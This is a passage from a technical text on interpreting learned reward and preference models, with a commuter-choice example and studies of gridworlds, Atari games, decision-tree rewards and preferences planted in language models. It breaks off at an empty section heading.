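A trained network may contain millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a preference. Researchers who want to know what people care about therefore study how the network's output depends on its inputs. They mostly use input gradients, Shapley values, partial dependence and counterfactual queries. The first two are kinds of feature attribution, which divides a model's output, or its sensitivity, among its inputs. Partial dependence is the model's average output as one input varies and the others keep their observed values. In a counterfactual query, a researcher changes an input and records how the output changes.

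All four describe the network, but only some of their answers have an economic meaning, such as how much money would make up for a longer journey. Suppose a network trained on commuters' choices has learned the following utility for a trip that costs c dollars and lasts t minutes:

u = −0.2c − 0.1t − 0.01ct

Because of the last term, each minute lowers utility more on an expensive trip. A $5, 20-minute trip has a utility of −1 − 2 − 1 = −4. A researcher wouldn't normally know this formula, but could get every number below by running the network on chosen inputs.

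### Gradients and the marginal rate of substitution

A gradient lists how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For this trip it is

∂u/∂c = −0.2 − 0.01t = −0.4 per dollar

∂u/∂t = −0.1 − 0.01c = −0.15 per minute

The ratio of these two numbers is the marginal rate of substitution, or how much of one attribute a person would give up for a little more of another. Neither number has an economic meaning alone, because nobody knows what a unit of utility is. Here the ratio is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 dollars a minute, so this traveller would pay 37.5 cents to save a minute, or $22.50 to save an hour. Transport economists call this the value of time and use it to judge whether a faster service is worth its cost.

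The ratio of the derivatives is meaningful even if utility is only ordinal. *Axioms of Consumer Preference and the Theory of Choice* (Autor, 2016) gives the proof. If we replace u with g(u), where g is any smooth function with a positive slope, the chain rule multiplies both derivatives by g′(u), which cancels in the ratio. Consumer theory can therefore describe exactly how people trade one good for another without measuring utility in units.

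Wang and colleagues calculate the ratio from the gradients of the choice probabilities instead of the gradients of the scores. The two methods agree if an option's cost and time affect only its own score. In their network, however, a higher train fare can also change the bus's score. The ratio then gives the trade-off between fare and time that keeps the train's share of travellers constant, which may differ from the trade-off that keeps a traveller equally satisfied.

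### Counterfactual queries

The gradient applies only to small changes. Suppose a new timetable makes the trip 10 minutes longer. Multiplying 0.375 by 10 gives an estimated price cut of $3.75 to make up for the extra time. To check this, a researcher can set t to 30 and lower c until the output returns to −4. This happens at c = 2, since −0.4 − 3 − 0.6 = −4, so a cut of $3 is enough. The gradient overstates the required cut because each extra minute lowers the output by less when the trip is cheaper.

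The same method gives a 10-minute trip a utility of −4 at a price of $10. The traveller would therefore pay $5 more to save 10 minutes but would accept $3 in return for losing 10. A planner who used 37.5 cents a minute would value either change at $3.75, which is $1.25 too low for the shorter trip and $0.75 too high for the longer one.

Economists call the $3 a compensating variation. It has a clear meaning because the query identifies combinations of inputs that leave the output unchanged. A query that only recorded the fall from −4 to −5.5 when the trip gets longer would give an answer in units of utility, and its size would be as hard to interpret as that of the raw gradient.

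A query also has to change only what the researcher intends to change. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally alters other relevant things. For example, a researcher who replaces a slow bus with a fast train to measure the value of time may also make the trip more comfortable.

Atrey and colleagues used counterfactual changes to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In the video game Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in a wall of bricks, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at gaps. When they moved the gap, the highlighting did not follow it. They also found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 earlier papers, and only three of those claims had further experimental evidence.

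### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the whole output among the inputs. The method starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values, and there are n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

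where |S| is the number of inputs in S.

The baseline is a free trip that takes no time, with a utility of 0. If we first raise the cost to $5, utility falls by 1, and raising the time to 20 minutes then lowers it by another 3. In the opposite order, time lowers it by 2 and cost by another 2. Averaged over the two orders, cost contributes −1.5 and time −2.5, which add up to −4. Cost therefore accounts for 37.5% of the total and time for 62.5%.

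The split between cost and time depends partly on a convention, so it does not by itself show that time matters more than money to this traveller. Cost alone contributes −1, time alone contributes −2, and the remaining −1 comes from the term that contains both. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out that Shapley values always divide such interactions equally. Shapley introduced the method in 1953 to share the gains from cooperation fairly among players, and an equal division makes sense when the players have equal claims. Cost and time have no such claims, and nothing in the traveller's preferences assigns half of the interaction to each.

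Changing the baseline can even reverse the sign of a Shapley value. If the baseline is a $10 taxi ride that lasts 10 minutes, which also has a utility of −4, the Shapley values are +1.75 for cost and −1.75 for time. Cost now counts in the trip's favour, although it counted against the trip when the baseline was a free trip. The taxi is the better baseline for a traveller choosing between the two, but many implementations default to zeros or the average of the training data.

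Researchers also disagree about how to handle the inputs outside S. They can fill them in from a baseline, as above, or average the output over the cases in the data that match the inputs in S. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the second approach can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose half the trips in the data cost $2 and last 10 minutes, the other half cost $8 and last 30 minutes, and the network's score is −0.1t. The average score is −2, and a long trip scores −3. In this data, every $8 trip lasts 30 minutes, so learning either the cost or the time moves the expected score from −2 to −3. Cost and time therefore each get −0.5, although the network doesn't use cost. In the paper's test on medical data, a linear model used three of ten inputs, and the second approach also gave credit to the other seven.

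Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They note that filling in inputs and averaging over matching cases give the same result only when the inputs are independent. They therefore propose a checklist of assumptions to report with any attribution. The checklist would help readers, but they couldn't use it to determine which baseline has an economic meaning.

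### Partial dependence and correlated inputs

Partial dependence describes a whole set of data instead of a single trip. For a model f with an input x that we want to study, it is

PD(x) = average over observations i of f(x, other inputs of observation i)

This example uses the same two kinds of trip, $2 for 10 minutes and $8 for 30 minutes, but the network now has the original utility function. A researcher finds the partial dependence at 10 minutes by setting every trip's time to 10, keeping the costs, and averaging the outputs. The result is (−1.6 − 3.4)/2 = −2.5. At 30 minutes it is (−4 − 7)/2 = −5.5, so each extra minute lowers the average utility by 0.15. The same calculation for cost gives 0.4 per dollar, so the ratio of the time effect to the cost effect is again 0.375.

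Partial dependence is an average, so it can hide differences between people. If half of travellers enjoy a busy carriage and half dislike it equally, the partial dependence on crowding is flat even though every traveller cares about crowding. To see the two groups, researchers can draw a separate curve for each observation, called an individual conditional expectation curve.

A worse problem is that two of the four outputs in the calculation were for trips that aren't in the data, $8 for 10 minutes and $2 for 30 minutes, so the network had no examples from which to learn their utilities. If its output for the $8, 10-minute trip were −1 instead of −3.4, the estimated effect of a minute would rise from 0.15 to 0.21, but every prediction for a real trip would be the same. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives young workers with long tenure as an example of this problem. *NObSP* (2026) notes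 that the curves for individual observations have the same weakness.

The usual alternative for correlated inputs is called accumulated local effects:

ALE(x) = ∫ from the lowest value to x of E[∂f/∂z | input = z] dz − constant

The constant makes the average effect zero. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains how to calculate the effect in practice. The calculation divides the input's range into short intervals and, for each observation in an interval, finds how much the output changes when the input moves from one end of the interval to the other. It then averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. The method doesn't evaluate the model on a 10-minute trip that costs $8 unless the data include trips like that.

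But the resulting curve can also mislead someone looking for preferences. Suppose that a traveller minds every minute equally at any given price, but an extra minute lowers utility by 0.12 on a $2 trip and by 0.18 on an $8 trip. If the price rises steadily from $2 for a 10-minute trip to $8 for a 30-minute trip, the method uses only cheap trips at 10 minutes and only expensive ones at 30. The curve therefore gets steeper, as if the traveller minded the thirtieth minute more than the tenth. This bend comes from the way prices vary with length, and it would disappear if the operator charged a flat fare.

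### Invariance as a test

Feature attribution, partial dependence and counterfactual queries give different kinds of answers. A useful test of whether an answer is about preferences is to change the reward function in ways the data can't rule out and see whether the answer stays the same. If it doesn't, it depends on something the data didn't determine.

If the data contain only rankings, we can replace u with −u². Since u is negative for every real trip, a trip with a higher u also has a higher −u², so the ranking of trips stays the same. The table shows how this affects the answers for the $5, 20-minute trip and, in the last row, for the two kinds of trip in the partial dependence example.

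| Quantity | Using u | Using −u² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for cost and time | −0.4 and −0.15 | −3.2 and −1.2 |
| Marginal rate of substitution | $0.375 a minute | $0.375 a minute |
| Price cut that offsets 10 extra minutes | $3 | $3 |
| Fall in output from 10 extra minutes | 1.5 | 14.25 |
| Shapley shares of cost and time, zero baseline | 37.5% and 62.5% | 40.6% and 59.4% |
| Ratio of partial dependence slopes | $0.375 a minute | $0.363 a minute |

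The marginal rate of substitution and the price cut pass the test. The Shapley shares fail it, and other transformations that keep the ranking could change them much more, putting cost's share anywhere between 0 and 50%. Partial dependence also fails, because it averages utilities across trips and the transformation gives more weight to the worst trips.

Attributions can change sign when there are more inputs or a range of baselines. Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied simple models with two inputs that predict a yes-or-no outcome in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* Such a model's output can be stated as log-odds or as a probability, and each increases with the other. They found cases where an input had a positive Shapley value for one and a negative value for the other, and cases where the most important input differed. In a logit choice model, the scores work like log-odds, so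 a researcher who explains the scores may disagree with one who explains the probabilities about what matters most to travellers.

One could object that choice frequencies contain more information than rankings. Under the logit rule, a trip with a utility of −4 beats one with a utility of −5 about 73% of the time. If the utilities were −16 and −25, it would win more than 99.9% of the time. These frequencies are easy to tell apart, so a logit model fixes the curvature of u and, for a given baseline, the Shapley values.

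However, the model determines the curvature only through its assumption about noise. Suppose people's errors multiply the burden of a trip, −u, instead of adding to it, so they misjudge long, expensive trips by more than short, cheap ones. For a suitable distribution of errors, a trip's chance of being chosen is inversely proportional to its burden. A trip with a burden of 4 then beats one with a burden of 5 in 5/9 ≈ 56% of choices. A flexible logit network trained on these choices would fit them perfectly with a score of −log(−u), although the real utility is u. Its marginal rate of substitution and price cut would be right, because the score ranks trips in the same order as u. But its curvature would be wrong, and Shapley values with a zero baseline would be undefined, because the logarithm of zero is not finite.

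### When the safer quantities fail

Some data fit utility functions that differ by more than a change of scale, and these functions can have different marginal rates of substitution. If every trip in the data lasts exactly four minutes for each dollar it costs, a network could learn the original function, −0.15t − 0.0025t², or −0.6c − 0.04c². All three give the same utility to every trip in the data, including −4 for the $5 trip. The value of time is $0.375 a minute in the first, infinite in the second and zero in the third.

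Inputs in real data are rarely so perfectly related, but strong correlations are common. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of inputs by importance can have all three of the following properties when inputs are collinear:

- It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the trained model.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
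- It is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of inputs.

The proof is short, and they checked it in Lean. Retraining can produce equally good models that rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one to the next. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. They recommend averaging Shapley values over at least 25 trained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. The tie is accurate, but it doesn't show what people want. Finding that out requires data in which cost and time vary separately.

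For choices over time, the data also can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. In the earlier gym example, the reward for a visit had opposite signs in the chore and pleasure versions, so the reward for a single action fails the test, however carefully one measures it. The difference in value between going and staying at home passes because it was the same in both versions.

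Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose handling this by searching equivalent reward functions for the one that is easiest to understand. One of their measures of simplicity is the average absolute size of the rewards. This is sensible for an engineer looking for faults in a reward function, since the simplified version leads to the same behaviour, but it could be misleading as evidence about preferences. The absolute rewards add up to 7 in the version where the person dislikes the gym and 2.5 in the version where they enjoy it, so the method would select the second, whatever the person feels.

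### Impossibility theorems for attribution

Even someone who wants to understand only the network, and not the people behind it, can be misled by attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. (This is a different sense of the word from the one Caraker and colleagues use.) It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values have both properties, and so does a popular method called Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

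IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the actual input and b is the baseline. For the original trip it also gives −1.5 and −2.5. (With −u², its shares are 38.5% and 61.5%, so it fails the invariance test too.)

Suppose two networks have trip length as their only input, and both give a score of 0 to a trip that takes no time. The first network's score falls steadily to −2 at 20 minutes. The second's falls to −3 at 15 minutes, then rises to −2 at 20. By completeness, the attribution for a 20-minute trip is −2 in both networks, even though a slightly longer trip would lower the first network's score and raise the second's.

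Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens when detecting any local behaviour, provided the class of models can vary freely away from the point of interest, as neural networks can. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a higher input would raise the output. If their rule is guaranteed to return "yes" at least 80% of the time when the correct answer is yes, then for some network where the correct answer is no, it will also return "yes" at least 80% of the time, so it is no better than random guessing.

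This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the output changed as the attributions suggested. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the networks are probably simpler, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

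A travel model with few inputs is closer to the tables than to the images, so gradients may work reasonably well there. A researcher can also build the network so that a higher cost always lowers the score. This fixes the direction of the effect but not its size, because an attribution of −2 is consistent with both a curve that is steep at 20 minutes and one that is almost flat there.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the network directly. If the changes to an input are small enough, gradients are guaranteed to detect whether the output is sensitive to it. Larger changes can be tested by running the network repeatedly on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would reliably show whether a group of ten inputs affects the output of a model whose slope is limited, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the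 number of inputs that can change together. For two inputs, such as cost and time, a grid of a few hundred runs would show nearly everything about how the output depends on them.

### From the network to the world

Even a perfect description of the network doesn't show what would happen if someone changed a fare. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes hospital data in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The model predicted deaths well, but using it to decide which patients could safely go home would have put people with asthma in danger.

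Zhao and Hastie point out that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 to estimate causal effects from observational data:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over observed values c of E[Y | X = x, C = c]

Here "do" means that someone sets X to x instead of just observing it, and C stands for the other inputs. If the network accurately predicts the average of Y, the right-hand side is its partial dependence. The two sides are equal if none of the other inputs is a consequence of X and if together they block every back-door path between X and Y, which roughly means that they account for all the common causes of X and Y. No plot can show whether these conditions hold, so a researcher has to know or assume what causes what.

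A missing common cause would bias the results of all the tools. Suppose comfortable trains are more expensive, and the network has no information about comfort. People often choose the expensive trains for their comfort, so the network learns that cost matters less than it does. If it learns a gradient of −0.2 per dollar instead of −0.4, the estimated value of time doubles to $0.75 a minute. The network could still predict choices among existing trains well, and the wrong estimate would pass the invariance test, because rescaling utility doesn't change the value of time.

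Including a consequence of X causes a different problem. If the network has an input for arriving late at work, the partial dependence on travel time holds lateness fixed, so it ignores one of the main reasons people dislike long trips. Zhao and Hastie distinguish the total effect of a variable from its direct effect, which excludes anything that acts through other inputs. In data on 506 areas around Boston, house prices are higher further from the city's employment centres. When Zhao and Hastie held an area's other characteristics fixed, the effect reversed, and homes close to the centres were worth more. They suggest that people like being near the centre but dislike things that come with it, such as crime. Estimating how much people value a short commute therefore requires the direct effect, but predicting the price of a house in the suburbs requires the total effect.

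The economists who collected the same data wanted to estimate how much people would pay for clean air, and assumed that a house's value changes smoothly with air quality. Zhao and Hastie fitted three machine-learning models (none of them neural networks) to the data. In the partial dependence plots, prices barely changed until pollution reached a high level, where they dropped, which casts doubt on that assumption. Zhao and Hastie assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other inputs, which is plausible, but they leave open whether the drop is causal or the result of something missing from the data. They think such plots can suggest causal hypotheses, which a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study should then test.

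## Tests on reward functions whose correct answer is known

A researcher who infers a preference from a network trained on human choices usually has nothing to check it against. One remedy is to write the reward function oneself, such as one point for reaching a goal, and train a network on data generated from it. The researcher can then inspect the network with a gradient map or another tool and compare the findings with the known function.

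If a tool's interpretation of the network doesn't match the known reward function, either the network failed to learn that function or the tool misdescribed the network. The more careful experiments therefore also run the network on inputs designed to show directly what it does.

### Goals in a gridworld

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used a small grid in which an agent (a program that chooses moves) has to reach a goal square, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it covers the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network to predict the true reward for each move from two pictures of the grid, one from before the move and one from after. This is much easier than learning from people's choices, because every training example includes the correct reward.

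The true rule needs both pictures, the first to show where the goal is and the second to show whether the agent now covers it. But gradient maps showed that the network's output depended mainly on the second picture. Michaud and colleagues therefore guessed that the network had learned another rule, which gives 1 if no goal is visible after the move and 0 otherwise. The two rules agree on all the training data, because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

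They tested the guess on hand-made pictures that never occur in this environment.

| Picture after the move | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent on one of them | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent on one of them | 1 | Negative |

The first two results fit the guess, and the third refined it. The network lowers its output when goals are visible, rather than simply giving a reward when none is. The gradient map could not have shown this, since many rules use only the second picture.

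Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners and left them there. The network's outputs were now wrong almost everywhere. They were about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 when it didn't. Yet decision rules trained on these outputs earned almost as much true reward as those trained on the true reward function, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one.

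A network can predict every reward in its training data, guide an agent well in a changed environment, and still contain the wrong rule. Someone who took the rule as a description of what the designer wanted would conclude that the designer disliked the sight of goals. Michaud and colleagues describe an environment where touching a certain object removes all the goals. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and receive none of the true reward.

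### Score displays in Atari games

Michaud and colleagues made occlusion maps for Atari games by blurring one region of the screen at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed. The true reward was 1 whenever the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the prediction depended most on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended most on the score display.

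The difference arises because Seaquest updates the displayed score at the moment of the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting a change in the digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this. When Michaud and colleagues hid the score, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became very noisy, as expected from the maps.

The maps were less useful for predicting how well an agent would play after training on each reward.

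| Game | Points after training on true reward | Points after training on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Unlike in the gridworld, the learned rewards did far worse than the true ones. The Breakout network had the more sensible-looking map but no better results, and hiding the score from the Seaquest network did not reduce its share. Michaud and colleagues give no margins of error, so the differences between the shares may be noise. But their explanation for the weak link between maps and results is convincing. The maps treat every change in output as equally important. Yet multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged, while swapping the rewards of the two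 best states can change it completely.

They also tried Shapley values and integrated gradients, and found that both performed poorly in these environments.

### What a highlighted region can establish

Atrey and colleagues' Breakout experiment cast doubt on the claim that a network aimed at gaps in the wall. They also ran similar tests on Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The networks they studied choose moves rather than compute rewards, but the maps work the same way for both.

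The maps for Amidar highlighted the displayed score almost constantly, which suggested that the network used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The player earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the highlighting hardly changed. The correlation between the highlighting and the loss of reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the strength of the highlighting was a poor guide to how much the score mattered.

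Atrey and colleagues also moved enemies closer to the player and further away, and found that the correlation between distance and highlighting was close to zero for all five enemies. Watching the game had given the impression that nearby enemies lit up more than distant ones, as one would expect if the network had learned to avoid them.

They conclude that such maps are tools for exploration, and that researchers should restate any explanation so that an experiment could refute it. The gridworld study did this by using the map to find a possible rule and the hand-made pictures to test it. Without the pictures, that rule would have been no better supported than the suggestion about enemies.

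Another useful check is to apply the tool to a network that can't have learned any preferences. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) did this with a system that recommends items from a written profile of the user's tastes. Gradients had picked out words in the profiles that looked like preferences. Of 20 such words, 11 also came up when the network had random starting weights. Shuffling the words in the profiles also changed the pattern very little (the correlation was 0.81). The paper therefore claims only that its maps describe the gradient method, not that they show what the system learned from users.

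### Explaining a reward with pairs of paths

Counterfactual queries can cover whole sequences of actions. Suppose a learned reward function gives a car an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane from the same position. A person who sees both numbers can guess that the function penalises swerving. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents an algorithm that searches for informative pairs of action sequences. It favours short, realistic sequences that are similar to each other but differ clearly in reward.

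One test of an algorithm for explaining reward functions used a simulated burning building where a player rescues people and fights the fire. A player trained on a known reward function produced 1,000 demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward function from them. The algorithm then generated pairs of paths to explain the inferred function.

Wehner and colleagues used a second network in place of a human reader and trained it on 800 of these pairs, described by 46 features such as the average distance from an object. On new paths, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of at most 0.60 with the inferred rewards, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. Training on randomly chosen pairs gave much worse results, which shows that the search helps. They suggest that the rest of the variation went unexplained because of too few examples, the choice of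 features, or noise in the inferred reward.

This score measures how well the explanations convey the inferred function, not whether that function matches the one the researchers wrote. The explanations could score perfectly even if inverse reinforcement learning had got the reward wrong. The measure correctly ignores shifts and changes of scale, but it does not ignore potential shaping. The study used one reward function in one environment and involved no human readers.

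### Reward functions built as decision trees

Instead of explaining a network after training, a researcher can build the reward function in a form that people can read. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used trees that sort each input through a few branching points until it reaches a leaf, which holds a reward. At each branching point, the simplest version computes

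P(left) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(w · x + b))]

where x is the input, the weights w and the constant b are learned, and β sets how sharp the decision is. The tree's output is the average of the leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. This output varies smoothly with the weights, so the tree can train on pairwise comparisons in the same way as a neural network. For a more readable answer, one can take the reward of the most probable leaf and ignore the others.

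Kalra and Brown's clearest result comes from CartPole, a simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole. The true reward was 1 for each step on which the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. They generated comparisons from this rule using random play. The trained tree had only three branching points, so it was easy to see that they depended on the angle of the pole and hardly at all on the position of the cart. In random play the pole nearly always falls long before the cart leaves the track, so the data contained little information about position.

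Each test lasted 200 steps, so the highest possible score was 200.

| Reward used in training | Cart starts near the centre | Cart starts near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, most probable leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, average of leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because nothing looks wrong until the cart starts somewhere unusual. The neural network had the same fault. They could see the fault in the tree before training an agent, but they found the network's only by training one and moving the starting point. This is the problem of correlated inputs again. A commuter dataset in which every long trip is expensive would hide a missing preference in the same way.

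The trees also revealed faults in the rewards learned for harder games. In Breakout, the tree gave rewards for missing bricks instead of for hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life. The tree gave no reward for states with the flash, so it treated destroying an enemy like losing a life. Agents trained on it moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a conventional network's reward did the same, but the fault wasn't visible in the network beforehand.

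Making a reward model readable lowers the reward that agents earn, and the loss grows with the difficulty of the task. On a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, where the reward was the value of the digit, agents trained on the readable version of the best tree earned 95% of the possible reward, against 99.5% for a neural network. With digits from 0 to 9, they earned 93%, against 98% for the network, but the tree needed four levels of branching and Kalra and Brown found it hard to interpret. In Breakout and Beam Rider, the best trees typically scored well below the neural network, and their output is hard to trace because they averaged over all their leaves.

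### Simplifying a disguised reward

Jenner and Gleave's method searches for the simplest reward function that differs from a given one only by potential shaping. To test it on a known reward, they started with a 10 × 10 grid that had a reward of 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. They disguised this reward with potential shaping, in one case using random potentials, until a map of it was unreadable. The method recovered something close to the undisguised reward each time. It also recovered a more complicated reward for following a particular path.

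When Jenner and Gleave trained reward functions on simulated comparisons or demonstrations, the simplified versions were still very noisy. In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the same method turned complicated but equivalent versions of the true reward into clean, simple ones. They therefore attribute the remaining noise to errors in the learned rewards. Without a known reward, they could not have ruled out that the learned rewards were correct and the method had failed to simplify them.

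However, the test favours the method because the planted rewards were simple and the method is biased towards simple rewards. The method would get the gym example wrong if a researcher planted the version in which the person dislikes exercise. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists the method as a way to evaluate learned rewards and suggests that features of the simplified reward may also hold for the original. This inference is reasonable for features that affect the best behaviour, but not for the reward of a single action.

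### Measuring the match

How close a learned reward is to the true one depends on how closeness is measured. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots learned rewards against true ones for every state-action pair. The match was good in a road-network task and weaker in a firefighting task. Even so, the learned rewards largely preserved the original order of preference when combined. The weaker match would matter for judging how strong a preference is, but much less for judging only its direction.

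The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how closely two reward functions agree in ranking a set of paths, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) recommends it over the usual test of training an agent and counting its points, because an agent's performance reflects only the paths that the learned reward ranks highest. The gridworld results support this, since agents there performed well on a reward that would fail elsewhere. Potential shaping doesn't affect the coefficient, provided the paths are complete and start from the same point.

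By this measure, success varies widely even when the true reward is a formula in a simulator. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares five learning methods on three tasks with simulated bodies. The coefficients ranged from 0.02 to 0.88 for a running cheetah and from −0.01 to 0.63 for a standing humanoid. The paper's own method came first on two tasks and fourth on the other. The interpretation of a learned reward may therefore depend heavily on which method produced it.

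### Planted preferences in language models

More recent experiments plant preferences that look like those in consumer research. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character's utility was

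U = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ + w₅z₅

where each z is the normalised value of an attribute. They drew the weights w at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones and common sense was no help. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing it the weights.

They then gave the model new pairs of options and estimated its weights from its choices by logistic regression, which is the logit choice rule with a weighted sum as the utility. The estimates correlated at 0.84 with the planted weights. When they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights estimated from its choices. Before any training on the characters' choices, this correlation was 0.10, so the answers were not just guesses about what people usually like. Training the model to report the weights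 of half the characters raised this correlation to 0.74 for the other half.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models, which let them look inside the networks. After 1,000 training steps, the weights estimated from the largest model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, but its own descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with the estimates. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Two smaller models learned to choose just as well, but their descriptions ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

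Atkinson and colleagues also used a form of integrated gradients to find which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for describing. The two sets of attributions were more alike in models whose descriptions were accurate (average similarity 0.34) than in the others (0.08). To check this, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount. This intervention supports the attribution results, as Atrey and colleagues recommend, but the scores overlap too much to classify a single model reliably.

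The regression succeeded partly because its form matched that of the planted utility. Both were weighted sums of the same five attributes. If the planted utility had included an interaction, like the one between cost and time in the commuter example, the regression would have had no term for it.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a more complicated known reward. They trained a language model with a known reward model, then tried to reconstruct the reward by comparing the language model's answers before and after training. Across five reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and original scores was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then split the reconstructed reward into features and had GPT-4o label the suspicious ones, with results such as "verbosity". The original reward model gives the correct total scores but no list of features to check these labels against.

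An ordinary reward model has no planted reward, so researchers have to rely on interventions. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name behaviours that a reward model favours. They checked each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring of two answers, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed both checks, depending on the models. If each rewrite had been equally likely to raise or lower the score, about 25% would have passed by chance. An explanation that passes identifies something that affects the score, but not necessarily something the annotators cared about.

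### From planted preferences to human ones

A test with a known reward can show whether a tool finds a structure that is present, but not whether human preferences have that structure. The simulated judges in these experiments follow much simpler rules than people do. In CartPole, they always preferred the sequence with more true reward. In Jenner and Gleave's hill-climbing task, they followed the logit rule exactly. Neither kind of judge has a reference point, is influenced by a third option, or tires after many comparisons.

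Failures on these tests therefore predict performance on human data better than successes do. A tool that can't find one goal in a small grid is unlikely to work out how commuters feel about crowded trains. Even a tool that recovers five planted weights can recover a person's weights only if that person's preferences follow a stable weighted sum.

Researchers can make the tests harder by simulating choosers who violate the tool's assumptions. Chan and colleagues simulated choosers with biases such as short-sightedness. Researchers could also simulate choosers whose preferences are circular or who choose at random, and check whether the tool still returns a confident estimate of what they want. These tests would show how a tool behaves when its assumptions fail, but measuring how often those assumptions fail for real people requires data from people.

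With such data, the correct answer is unknown. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that real options usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference led to a choice. Their method describes in plain language the preferences that a model has inferred and lets people correct them. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the corrections improved predictions of choices that the model had not trained on. This is some evidence that the corrections contained real information about what people wanted, but it only tests prediction, and people's accounts of their own preferences may be wrong in ways that held-out choices do not reveal.

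## Experiments with human choices between gambles

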